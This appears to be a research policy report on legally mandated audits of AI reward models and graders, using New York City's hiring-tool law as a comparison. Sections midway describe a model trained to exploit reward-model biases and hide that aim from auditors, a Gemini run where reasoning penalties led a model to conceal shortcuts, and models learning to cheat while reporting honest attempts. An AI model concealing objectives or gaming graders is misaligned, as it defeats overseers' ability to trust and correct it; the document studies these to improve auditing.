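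Apollo's main argument for outside assessors is that developers have less reason to look for faults that don't hurt them. Developers already investigate faults that make a model less capable or less usable, and they know their own systems far better than an outsider could. Apollo therefore doubts that it can sell these assessments to developers as help with debugging, since outsiders are most needed where the developer has least to gain from finding a fault.

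One reader accepted the proposal's central claim but disputed this step. The reader wrote that developers search hard for ways a model could cheat its graders, but that people on a single internal team share blind spots. This is why companies with strong security teams still pay outsiders to attack their systems. The GPT-4o episode supports this objection, since OpenAI missed the problem despite strong commercial reasons to avoid an embarrassing release.

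The incentive argument applies to some attributes better than others. Long answers use more of a developer's computing power, and both StepFun and DeepSeek penalised length without being legally required to. Developers have less incentive to penalise flattery, because it can raise user ratings. A grader that works less well for speakers of African American Language may do its developer very little harm, and tests of average quality would barely show the problem.

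Attributes also differ from scheming in that most can be checked in the released model, which weakens the case for inspecting a whole run. An appendix to the proposal gives the example of a checkpoint that often uses slurs. If the released model no longer does, the earlier behaviour has no bearing on safety, because anyone can check the released model for slurs. The appendix also describes an exception, a model that steers its answers on policy slightly towards a sponsor's agenda. No single answer would reveal the bias, and the pattern across many answers would be hard to prove from the finished model alone, but the cause would probably be visible in the training data. A slight political slant would be similarly difficult to audit, even if nobody intended it.

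Apollo has since begun similar work. In November 2026 it announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, where one of their four subjects is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns that subject into a claim a developer should be able to defend: "Subversion was not incentivized during training." A law could similarly require a developer to state that its training did not reward flattery, and require the auditor to check the statement against the graders and the data. None of the four subjects in the pilot concerns flattery, political slant or the treatment of different groups.

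### A hidden objective built on reward-model errors

In 2025 Anthropic tested auditing methods by having four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a replica from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data so that other researchers could try their own methods on it.

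They first trained Llama on artificial documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for numbers with needless decimal places. They then used pairs of answers to train it to favour those that exploited the biases, but left five biases out of this stage. The model learned to exploit those five as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of habits. According to the documents, reward models also gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. Finally, they trained the model to act on that bias by hiding its aim when questioned.

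Before the last stage, an automated questioner could get the model to confess. Afterwards the confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the questioner was given the secret or could write the opening words of the model's reply. Two indirect methods also failed: having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and having it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. On Anthropic's original model, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

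Examining the model's internal activity was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates that activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents describing the biases. But the researchers did not repeat the contest between teams, and they were unsure whether this feature would have led a team to the hidden aim. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

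Tests of the trained model can still be useful for finding attributes, even though questioning failed. The last stage of training concealed the model's aim, but the model kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate. An auditor whose list of attributes included needless decimal places could have counted them in the model's answers. Questioning could not reveal why the model added them, or which attributes were missing from the auditor's list. Inspecting the training data would presumably have revealed both, because the documents described every bias. Real training data is much less helpful, so this is close to the easiest case for a data inspection.

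Automated auditors have the same weakness. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench, a benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use in practice largely failed against models hardened to resist them. Rosu and Wang trained a small model to be a better auditor, and it eventually matched a much stronger one. But under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

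### A penalty that reached the wrong text

A sensible reward can cause trouble because of where a developer applies it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

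As a rough estimate, if shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The large drop in vocabulary would therefore exaggerate the drop in disclosure, and both drops would hide an increase in the behaviour Google wanted to discourage.

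In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably did cause the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison does not show whether the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts. The run is good evidence of how such a fault works, but it was small and was not part of any production model, so it is no evidence that the released Gemini has the fault.

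An auditor who gave this grader solutions with and without shortcuts would have found that it penalised the shortcuts, as Google intended, and might well have passed it. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to know that the grader also read the reasoning. The right test was to compare its scores for the same shortcut with and without an admission. An attribute audit can easily measure that difference, but only if the auditor tests the grader on the text it receives in training.

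The results of testing the finished model would also have depended on what the auditor checked. An auditor who searched its reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving, while one who examined its solutions would have found it getting worse. Comparing checkpoints would have shown the two measures diverging. A process review would have helped only after someone at Google noticed the mistake, since a log of decisions doesn't include accidents that nobody has seen.

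Like Google, Anthropic has made this kind of mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes several incidents. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood warns that after such training, people may see poor behaviour and wrongly believe it was unintentional. It also notes that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

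Problems in a finished system don't always come from the grader. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models consistently learned to cheat. A model trained with the usual penalty for drifting from its original behavior still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Testing the grader would not have revealed this, because the cause was the penalty, a separate training setting.

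An auditor who can name an attribute in advance should therefore test the trained model to establish whether users are affected, and examine the graders to look for a cause. The table shows what each kind of audit can contribute.

| What the auditor examines | What this can establish | What this cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or other grader | Which attributes change its scores, and by how much | How the trained model behaves once other graders and training stages have had their effect |
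| Checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared or faded during training | Whether a grader rewarded it |
| Training data, with the graders in place | Whether training rewarded a behaviour on real tasks | Whether the behaviour lasted until release |
| Log of the developer's decisions | How the developer responded to faults it noticed | Faults that nobody noticed or recorded |
| Trained model | Whether a named attribute appears in its answers under test | Why it appears, or whether the model acts differently outside tests |

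## Deciding which training components the duty covers

A law that requires audits of graders has to define "grader," and a poor definition can let a developer comply fully without anyone examining the components that matter. Local Law 144 had a similar problem when the rule implementing it narrowed the statute's central term.

### How New York City narrowed its definition

New York City's original bill placed the audit duty on companies selling hiring software. It covered systems based on statistical theory that automatically filter candidates to establish a preferred one, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, proposed a wider scope in *Int 1894-2020, Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2020), covering any software, system or process that aims to "automate,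 aid, or replace" human decisions about employment.

The law the New York City Council passed in November 2021 moved the duty to employers. It covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and excludes, among other things, junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets and data sets. The law does not define how much assistance is substantial, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did so by rule.

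The department's first draft, in September 2022, gave the phrase three meanings: relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached some other way. Whether a tool counted now depended on the employer's procedure as well as on the tool. Mondaq's *New York Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI Employment Law* noted that the draft appeared to narrow the law to tools whose output was the most important factor.

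Business groups asked for an even narrower rule. In *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the city to delete the third meaning, or at least the words "or modify". The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, asked the city in *Proposed rules relating to the use of automated employment decision tools* (2022) to delete the third meaning and exempt tools that do not produce a final employment decision. After the second draft, the law firm Gibson Dunn asked on a client's behalf for more clarity about what the definition covered, in *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules for Implementing Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022).

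Civil-rights and research groups argued the other way. In *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that an employer could weight several tools equally, so that none outweighed the rest and the law covered none of them. A tool with 40% of the weight might escape the law, while one with 15% would be covered if every other factor had less weight. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, wanted audits of all algorithmic scoring, regardless of how much weight the employer intended to give it.

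The two sides largely agreed on the facts. The Chamber wrote that most employers treat a tool's output as one factor among many, and Data & Society wrote that humans usually make the final choice from a pool that software has already sorted. The Chamber argued that such tools should therefore be exempt, while Data & Society said this proved that the definition would exclude most of the market. Data & Society added that people whose employers encourage them to trust a score usually follow it, even when told to use their own judgement.

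The second draft dropped "or modify", as the Chamber had requested as a fallback. In *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology called the change a loophole that "could swallow the law", because an employer could label the output a recommendation and let managers rubber-stamp it. The final rule kept the narrower wording. Business groups did not get everything they wanted, since a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage can still need an audit. The city also slightly widened its definition of machine learning. But a tool that fails all three tests is exempt no matter how its makers built it.

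The same wording would work badly for graders. Under a rule modelled on New York's, only the main grader in the earlier example, with 70% of the weight, would clearly need an audit. But according to OpenAI, the signal that probably helped make GPT-4o flatter users was added alongside the primary one. A developer with ten equally weighted graders might not have to audit any of them.

### What 391 employers posted

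In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured how the law worked in its first months. They randomly chose 391 employers from a list of 511, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for each employer's audit report and notice to candidates, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

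The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The data can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because outsiders can't distinguish violations from lawful reasons for a missing audit or notice. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and withheld it, or posted it somewhere the students did not look. A notice may also be missing because employers are allowed to send notices by post or email.

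When an employer posts no audit, the public cannot tell whether it broke the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The compliance rate could have been anywhere from 5%, if all 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 14 that posted the required audit did.

The researchers then emailed the employers with help from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the searches had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. All 23 may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check.

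The counts have limits. Employers that recruit at Cornell offer mostly professional jobs, and the students did not apply, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The two late audits also show that the searches were incomplete. Some of the researchers also worked at Data & Society, which had opposed the narrow definition. None of this weakens the main argument much, because it follows from the wording of the rule. Later evidence also supports it. In December 2025 the state comptroller found that the city had trouble identifying violations where employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

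A regulator of frontier AI would have one advantage over New York's, because there are few frontier developers and it could easily contact them all. But if a developer filed audits of three graders, the regulator would not know whether the developer had used three or thirty, or why it had left out the rest.

### Five training methods and one narrow definition

Suppose a statute covers "reward models" in the usual technical sense of models trained on preference data to score answers. That definition fits the classic method, which is based on human choices, but fits the other common methods less well.

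A developer that grades answers with a rubric could accurately say that nobody trained its judge on preference data to score them. Most of the criteria are in the rubric, so an auditor who received the judge model without the rubric would miss them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a harder case because it has no separate reward model. The developer collects the same preference data but uses it to adjust the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry training penalty but replaces each answer's score with the implied score described earlier, (1/k) × log(new probability / starting probability).

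An auditor can measure what this training rewarded by comparing the model before and after. Suppose a flattering answer and a blunt one each had a 2% chance before training, and the chances afterward are 3% and 1.5%. The flattering answer is now twice as likely as the blunt one. If the scaling factor k is 1, the implied reward gap is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% predicted preference for flattery. The auditor can also count how often the more flattering answer won in the preference data. Both tests work without a reward model, but a statute that named only reward models would not require them.

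In Constitutional AI, a language model chooses between responses using written principles. If the developer trains a reward model on those choices, a statute limited to reward models covers that model but not the language model or the principles that shaped it. If the developer uses the choices for direct preference optimization (DPO) instead, the statute doesn't apply, because DPO doesn't train a separate reward model.

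Programs that check mathematics also fall outside the duty, and for most attributes this does little harm. They can still have quirks, such as accepting "0.5" but rejecting "0,5", which would penalise the way people write decimals in much of Europe. A developer might also describe a verifier as a program even if it is partly a language model. StepFun's verifiers were partly language models.

The table compares the narrow definition with a broader one, which covers anything that supplies or filters a training score.

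| Training method | Covered as a "reward model"? | Covered as something that "supplies or filters a training score"? | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model trained on human choices | Yes | Yes | Its scores, and the choices it learned from |
| Language model with a rubric | Doubtful | Yes | The judge together with its rubrics |
| Direct preference optimisation | No | Doubtful, since the data record choices and not scores | The preference data, and the model before and after training |
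| AI-written comparisons under written principles | Only a reward model trained on them, if there is one | Doubtful for the judge, which picks answers without scoring them | The judge's choices under each principle |
| Program that checks mathematics | No | Yes | Which correct answers it rejects |

### Defining a component by what it does

The broader definition is close to what Wright and colleagues recommend for hiring. They would base the law's coverage on a system's purpose and include anything that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. For training, though, the word "score" makes it unclear whether DPO and AI judges are covered. A better definition would cover any model, program, written instruction, data set or procedure that a developer uses to decide which answers training makes more or less likely.

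That wording covers all five methods. It names data sets, which Local Law 144 excludes from its definition of hiring tools. Copying that exclusion into a law on AI training would exempt preference data, which is most of what there is to audit under DPO.

The wording also covers much that nobody wants to audit. The first stage of language-model training makes some text more likely than other text at every step, so all of it would count. The code that removes duplicate documents and the filter that discards answers cut off halfway would count too. The people who label preference data would count as part of a "procedure", although an auditor should examine their instructions and pooled choices, not each worker. A developer that generates a separate rubric for every prompt could have hundreds of thousands of covered components.

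Business groups already object to definitions of this kind. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) gave the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's view of a new package of New York City bills, including Introduction 2602, which would require third-party validation before companies could market, sell or deploy AI systems. The Chamber argued that the package's broad definitions could cover routine software and customer-service tools, and that the validation bill did not distinguish adequately between levels of risk. It asked for duties limited to clearly defined high-risk uses, and for assessment and documentation instead of mandatory approval.

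The Chamber has an interest in narrow definitions and has been asking New York for them since at least 2022, but the complaint about breadth is fair. A drafter could address it without narrowing the definition. The developer would have to list every component the definition covers, but would need a full attribute audit only for those whose output could plausibly depend on a named attribute.

The law could safely exempt ordinary next-word training and filters that look only for duplicates or damaged files. Not every routine component should be exempt, though. A filter that discards unfinished answers also discards many long ones, so it can favour brevity as effectively as a length penalty. And if the law exempted all data selection in the first stage of training, a developer could make its choices about tone or politics there instead. Filters that select text by its content should at least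 stay on the list.

For machine-written rubrics, it makes sense to audit the process that produces them rather than every rubric. The auditor would test the model that writes the rubrics, the instructions it follows, and a random sample of the results. If 3% of rubrics reward agreeing with the user, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Which developers the duty covers

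The breadth of the definition matters less if the law applies only to a few companies. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heavier duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York State's RAISE Act also limits its duties to large developers. Similar thresholds would exempt universities and small companies, which often train reward models for research.

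The compute threshold has to apply to the model that the grader helps train, not to the grader itself. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a grader with eight billion parameters, built on a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the California threshold. A law that applied the threshold to the grader would exempt this one even if it had been used to train the largest model in the world.

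Compute is also an imperfect guide to the harm from flattery or a political slant. Lawmakers chose it mainly with dangerous capabilities in mind, which tend to grow with scale, whereas this harm depends more on how many people use the system. A small model trained to imitate a larger one can pick up the larger one's habits with a fraction of the compute and reach a huge audience inside a free app. A revenue threshold would miss that app too. A drafter worried mainly about flattery and slant should probably add a threshold for the number of users, so that a developer is covered if it passes either test.

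Developers can also buy graders or preference data from other companies, which could make audits harder. In New York, employers mostly lease their hiring tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's system and training data. The duty should still fall on the company that trains the final model, since it decides how to combine the graders. But the law would have to bar that company from using a purchased grader unless the seller lets the auditor test it.

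### When a change requires a new audit

In 2022, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Data Industry Association asked New York City whether the law required an audit every year or only when an employer replaced or materially modified a tool. The city chose to require one every year.

A yearly audit suits a tool that changes little, but graders can change several times within one training run. If OpenAI had passed an annual audit in January 2025, the audit would still have been valid in April, when the company released a version of GPT-4o trained with an additional signal from user ratings.

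The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, which is a problem for the obvious alternative of requiring a new audit after any material change. In the earlier example of two graders that disagree about flattery, the flattering answer scores higher once the user-rating signal has about 38% of the weight. A law that exempted changes of less than ten percentage points would exempt a move from 35% to 40%, which makes the flattering answer score higher, but would require a new audit for a move from 5% to 30%, after which the blunt answer still scores higher.

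A trigger based on the graders' results would be better. After the first full audit, the auditor keeps a fixed set of counterfactual pairs. Whenever the developer saves a checkpoint, it runs these pairs through its current graders, with their current weights. A new audit is due if the reward gap on any attribute moves by more than a set amount, or if the preferred answer flips in more than a set share of pairs. With ten attributes and 1,000 pairs for each, each grader must produce 20,000 scores per checkpoint, far fewer than training requires. The method also works for a system like DeepSeek-V4, whose grader changes throughout training. If every change counted as material, the developer of such a system could never finish an audit.

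Whatever the pairs show, a developer should need a new audit when it adds a grader, since the old pairs may not test what that grader rewards. It should also need one when it moves an existing reward model to a new base model, since reward models inherit leanings from their base, or when it changes what a grader reads. In Google's faulty run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, which pairs containing only final answers would not have revealed. The developer should therefore send the pairs through the same software that feeds the grader during training.

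None of this has to stop a training run. The developer can save a copy of the graders for the auditor and keep training, provided the audit is complete before release. The law should also let a developer return immediately to an audited version without a new audit. If OpenAI had needed a new audit before restoring the previous GPT-4o, users would have had the flattering version for longer.

### Making developers justify what they leave out

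Even with a good definition, a developer will have to decide which components it covers. Employers make the equivalent decision under New York's rule, and one that decides its whole tool is exempt does not have to explain why. Yet the rule requires explanations for smaller omissions. An auditor who leaves out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's numbers, and a summary based on test data must include the reason the auditor did not use historical data.

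For graders, the law could require developers to file a statement with the regulator for every listed component they do not submit for audit. The statement would describe what the component reads, what it produces and how training uses the result, and give the specific reason for the exemption. Someone could then check whether the statement was true, and the named executive who signed it would be answerable if it was false.

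Some employers in New York have volunteered something similar, and their statements show why a regulator needs to read them. The students found one company that had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others told candidates that they did not rely solely on such tools. That is not enough for an exemption, because a tool also counts if it outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human decision. If an employer made that argument in a filing, a regulator could reject it and order an audit.

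Signed statements would not expose a component that the developer had left off the list. To find one, the auditor would need to compare the list with the training run's configuration files, which specify which graders the software calls and how it weights them. Any component that appeared in those files but not on the list would be a clear breach, and the developer could not argue that it was out of scope.

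## Choosing the attributes and building a valid test

Once the auditor knows which graders to examine, someone has to decide which attributes to test for. The auditor then needs counterfactual pairs, meaning responses that differ only in the attribute being tested, and these are hard to make. A rewrite that adds flattery usually adds words too, so a careless test could lead the auditor to conclude that a grader rewards flattery when it only rewards length.

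### Who writes the list

The text of Local Law 144 fixes the attributes to be tested as race, ethnicity and sex, and leaves out age and disability. It takes its categories from a federal form on which larger employers already report the make-up of their staff. A grader audit does not need such records because the auditor writes the prompts. The auditor can therefore test whether a grader treats a 70-year-old or a wheelchair user differently without using personal data.

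A statutory list suits attributes of people, which discrimination law already names and which change slowly. It suits attributes of answers much less well, because a legislature might list length and flattery but would not think to list extra spaces between words. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a reward model at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard often scored an answer higher when it had three spaces between words.

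A standards body could revise the list of attributes every year and publish test methods with it. However, the companies under audit would probably supply much of the body's expertise, and so would help decide which of their own habits count as faults. The third option is open search, in which the auditor looks for whatever the reward model rewards. This depends less on predicting which attributes will matter, but two auditors may search in different ways, which makes results hard to compare across developers.

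A law could combine the three approaches. The statute would name the attributes of people, a standards body would maintain the list of attributes of answers, and every audit would include some open search.

### Attributes that need a norm

Whether an attribute of the user should affect a score depends on both the attribute and the prompt. If someone asks how to boil an egg, their race has no bearing on which answer is better. If someone asks for an exercise plan, their age does matter, because a good plan for an 80-year-old differs from one for a 20-year-old. The auditor therefore has to choose prompts for which the attribute being tested is irrelevant.

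Length, confidence and refusal are different, because a good grader should sometimes respond to them. People also disagree about whether it should reward or penalise them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven sets of preference data. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers, refusals won 31 points less often, often to the benefit of toxic content. Reward models trained on these two datasets would probably respond to refusal in opposite directions. An auditor could measure both effects accurately but could not call either a fault without a statement of what the assistant ought to refuse.

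Confidence raises the same problem. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists six suspected biases of one open reward model, including biases toward assertive wording and toward precise statements of uncertainty. In the paper's example, a user expects a system to be about 70% accurate, give or take two points between runs. The suspect answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to 70%. Nothing in the prompt supports those figures, so a grader should not reward them. But an answer that repeated the two-point variation would be better than one that left it out, and a crude test for uncertain language would count rewarding that as a bias too.

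A norm has to state when the attribute may change the score. The table suggests some that a standards body could start from.

| Attribute | Possible norm | Evidence of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, age or disability, where irrelevant to the request | The preferred answer stays the same | Changing the person changes which answer scores higher |
| Length | Extra words earn credit only for useful content | A padded answer outscores the original |
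| Confidence | Confident wording helps only a correct answer | A confident wrong answer outscores a hedged wrong one |
| Refusal | The grader follows a published policy on what to refuse | A refusal outscores a good answer to a permitted request, or the reverse for a forbidden one |
| Political slant | Equally accurate statements from either side score alike | One side scores higher across many matched topics |

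The norm also determines how to interpret the scores. Suppose a grader scores a correct answer 2.0 when confident and 1.6 when hedged, and a wrong answer 1.0 when confident and 0.6 when hedged. This grader is faulty because it adds 0.4 for confidence whether or not the answer is correct. A second grader scores the correct answer the same way but gives the wrong one 0.6 when confident and 1.0 when hedged. Its average reward gap for confidence is zero, so an audit that reported only the average would miss that it rewards confidence in correct answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, as the norm requires.

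Researchers sometimes use another AI system's preferences as the standard. Wang and colleagues counted an attribute as a bias if the reward model favoured it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did not. This method is easy to apply and reasonable for attributes such as triple spaces, but it works less well where people disagree about values. One suspected bias that passed their filters was advising a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. In a compulsory audit of Anthropic, this method would also make the company's own product the standard.

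Norms may also need to vary by type of request. In the same study, the reward model showed no preference for lists across 512 varied prompts, but a strong preference across 64 requests for how-to guides. Numbered steps often help in a how-to guide, so this preference may well be appropriate.

### Building the pairs

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why the easiest way to test an attribute is misleading. That test compares the average score of existing answers that have the attribute with the average of those that don't. If the negative reviews in a collection also contain more typos, a grader that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize negativity.

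Asking a language model to rewrite each answer is better, but rewriting has side effects. GPT-4o tended to correct typos even when told to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues used this tendency to build a test in which the true effect should be about zero. They misspelt words in film reviews, but only in those that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening letter affected an open reward model's scores. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores directly would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

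A second rewrite corrects this error. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of comparing one with the original, gives the right answer of zero. Over the whole collection, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewrites got steadily worse. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so an auditor has little reason to skip the second rewrite.

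For well-known reward models, too, simple comparisons showed much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That probably goes too far as a general claim, because Fein and colleagues still found a length bias in strong reward models in 2026. But the choice of method can affect how well a bias seems to have been corrected. The developer of one model tried to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length. Double rewriting showed less improvement than the simple comparison did, and suggested that the new model might have begun to penalise complexity.

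Rewriting twice removes only side effects that are the same in both directions. Adding a compliment makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter, so the difference in length remains. The auditor needs a control, such as a neutral sentence as long as the compliment. If the compliment raises the score by 0.3 and the neutral sentence raises it by 0.2, only 0.1 can be attributed to flattery. A paraphrase that doesn't change any listed attribute is also a useful control. If paraphrasing typically moves scores by 0.2, an attribute that moves them by 0.25 deserves less attention than it first seems to.

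Any single rewriter also has its own style. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to write both members of each pair, so that a bias had to show up across different writing habits. Tests of personal attributes can sometimes avoid this problem. Demir and colleagues swapped the race or sex stated in the prompt, which changes only a word or two and leaves the answer the same.

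### Swapping the order and repeating the run

Graders that compare two answers side by side may favour whichever comes first. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), a protocol published in November 2026, shows how large this effect can be. It audited twelve models for social bias. Most were "decision models", which return a choice with probabilities instead of text and which companies use for jobs such as routing support tickets and scoring job candidates. The audit asked each multiple-choice question twice, with two of the options swapped. For most models, it also repeated the runs with different random seeds and batch sizes to measure how often answers changed for no relevant reason. The audit covered 1,638,000 decisions.

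Swapping the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. Another test presented two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. In the most extreme case, the model identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The model was in effect answering yes every time, but the average of 0.50 looks like perfect balance. An auditor therefore has to report the result for each order as well as the average.

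The protocol also records the probabilities behind each choice. One commercial model, Jev, correctly answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the questions that gave too little information, but more of its remaining probability went to the stereotyped answer than to the other. One earlier audit of Jev found that its verdicts shifted with gender, and another found no demographic effect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to differences in the tests. If a law required an audit without specifying the protocol, developers could presumably choose between such results.

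None of these models is a reward model, but the swap applies directly to any grader that compares two answers, such as StepFun's. The answer-order bias that Fein and colleagues found suggests that conventional reward models need a version of the swap too.

### Human review and realistic prompts

Automated checks cannot settle whether a pair is fair, so people should read a random sample of the pairs without knowing which attribute the rewriter meant to change, and describe the differences they notice. If many of them mention tone when the target was length, the pairs need more work. When the target is dialect, the readers should be people who speak it, because comparing scores would not reveal that a machine-written version sounds unnatural.

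The prompts matter as much as the answers. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to sort public chat logs into coherent groups, so they chose 20 topics themselves and had a language model write prompts on them. They acknowledge that real users may ask different things. An auditor working inside a developer could instead draw prompts at random from the training run, which would also weight each topic by its share of training. The preference for lists in how-to guides, for example, would matter more if such requests made up a fifth of training than if they made up a thousandth.

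### The dispute over image scorers

Two studies of image reward models show how much these choices can matter. Developers use these models' picture scores to train image generators, pick the best of several outputs or filter training data. Image reward models also allow cleaner experiments than text reward models do, because a researcher can change a single property more precisely in a picture than in a paragraph.

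*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first tested how images change when a generator is optimized for a high score. The researchers started with generated images of people at work whose race and sex were known, then adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score. The prompts did not mention race or sex. With the scorer HPS, an average of 89.2% of the images that started as non-White were classified as White afterward, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images that started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. In a separate test with the scorer PickScore, the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

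The researchers then scored existing sets of matched images that differed mainly in the person's race and sex. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". Scores also tended to follow the actual sex ratio of each occupation, with male faces scoring higher for male-dominated jobs.

Race is an attribute of the *answer* here. Pictures of different people compete under the same prompt, so even a constant bonus for one race does harm by affecting which picture wins. But according to the paper, its images "are not strict counterfactuals", because they can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Some of the measured gap could come from those differences.

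Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made a much narrower change, lightening or darkening only the skin pixels of a picture, in three steps each way. The experiment used four scorers and covered 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated faces.

LAION-Aesthetics, a scorer used to filter training images, clearly gave darker skin higher scores on the generated faces. Selecting the highest-scoring of four candidates shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, or about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale. On the real faces, the same selection shifted it by 0.2 degrees, which is indistinguishable from zero. The scorer mostly scored the original photograph above both lighter and darker versions.

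To check this explanation, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore penalized these images about as much as before. Both seem to have been responding to the fact that the photograph was altered, which could have looked like a preference about skin without this control.

The paper's title overstates its results. Only LAION-Aesthetics penalised every kind of alteration that Xu tried, and PickScore rewarded strong blurring. The effects on generated faces also did not always reverse on real ones. With PickScore, selection favoured darker skin in both sets, and the shift shrank from 5.2 degrees on generated faces to 3.2 on real ones. With HPSv2, the shift reversed, from 14.3 degrees towards darker skin to 4.3 towards lighter. The results support the claim that tests on generated faces can get the direction or size of an effect wrong,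 but they don't show that scorers are free of demographic bias.

Xu's results also don't refute the earlier study, as Xu says explicitly. Changing the lightness of someone's skin does not change their perceived race, which also depends on hair and facial features. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered using skin tone as a stand-in for race but rejected the idea, partly because lighting in generated images affects skin tone so much. Xu's results support that worry. The earlier study's finding that optimisation turns images of other groups into images of White people still stands, but it has a weakness, because the tool that classified race was built on CLIP, as were several of the scorers.

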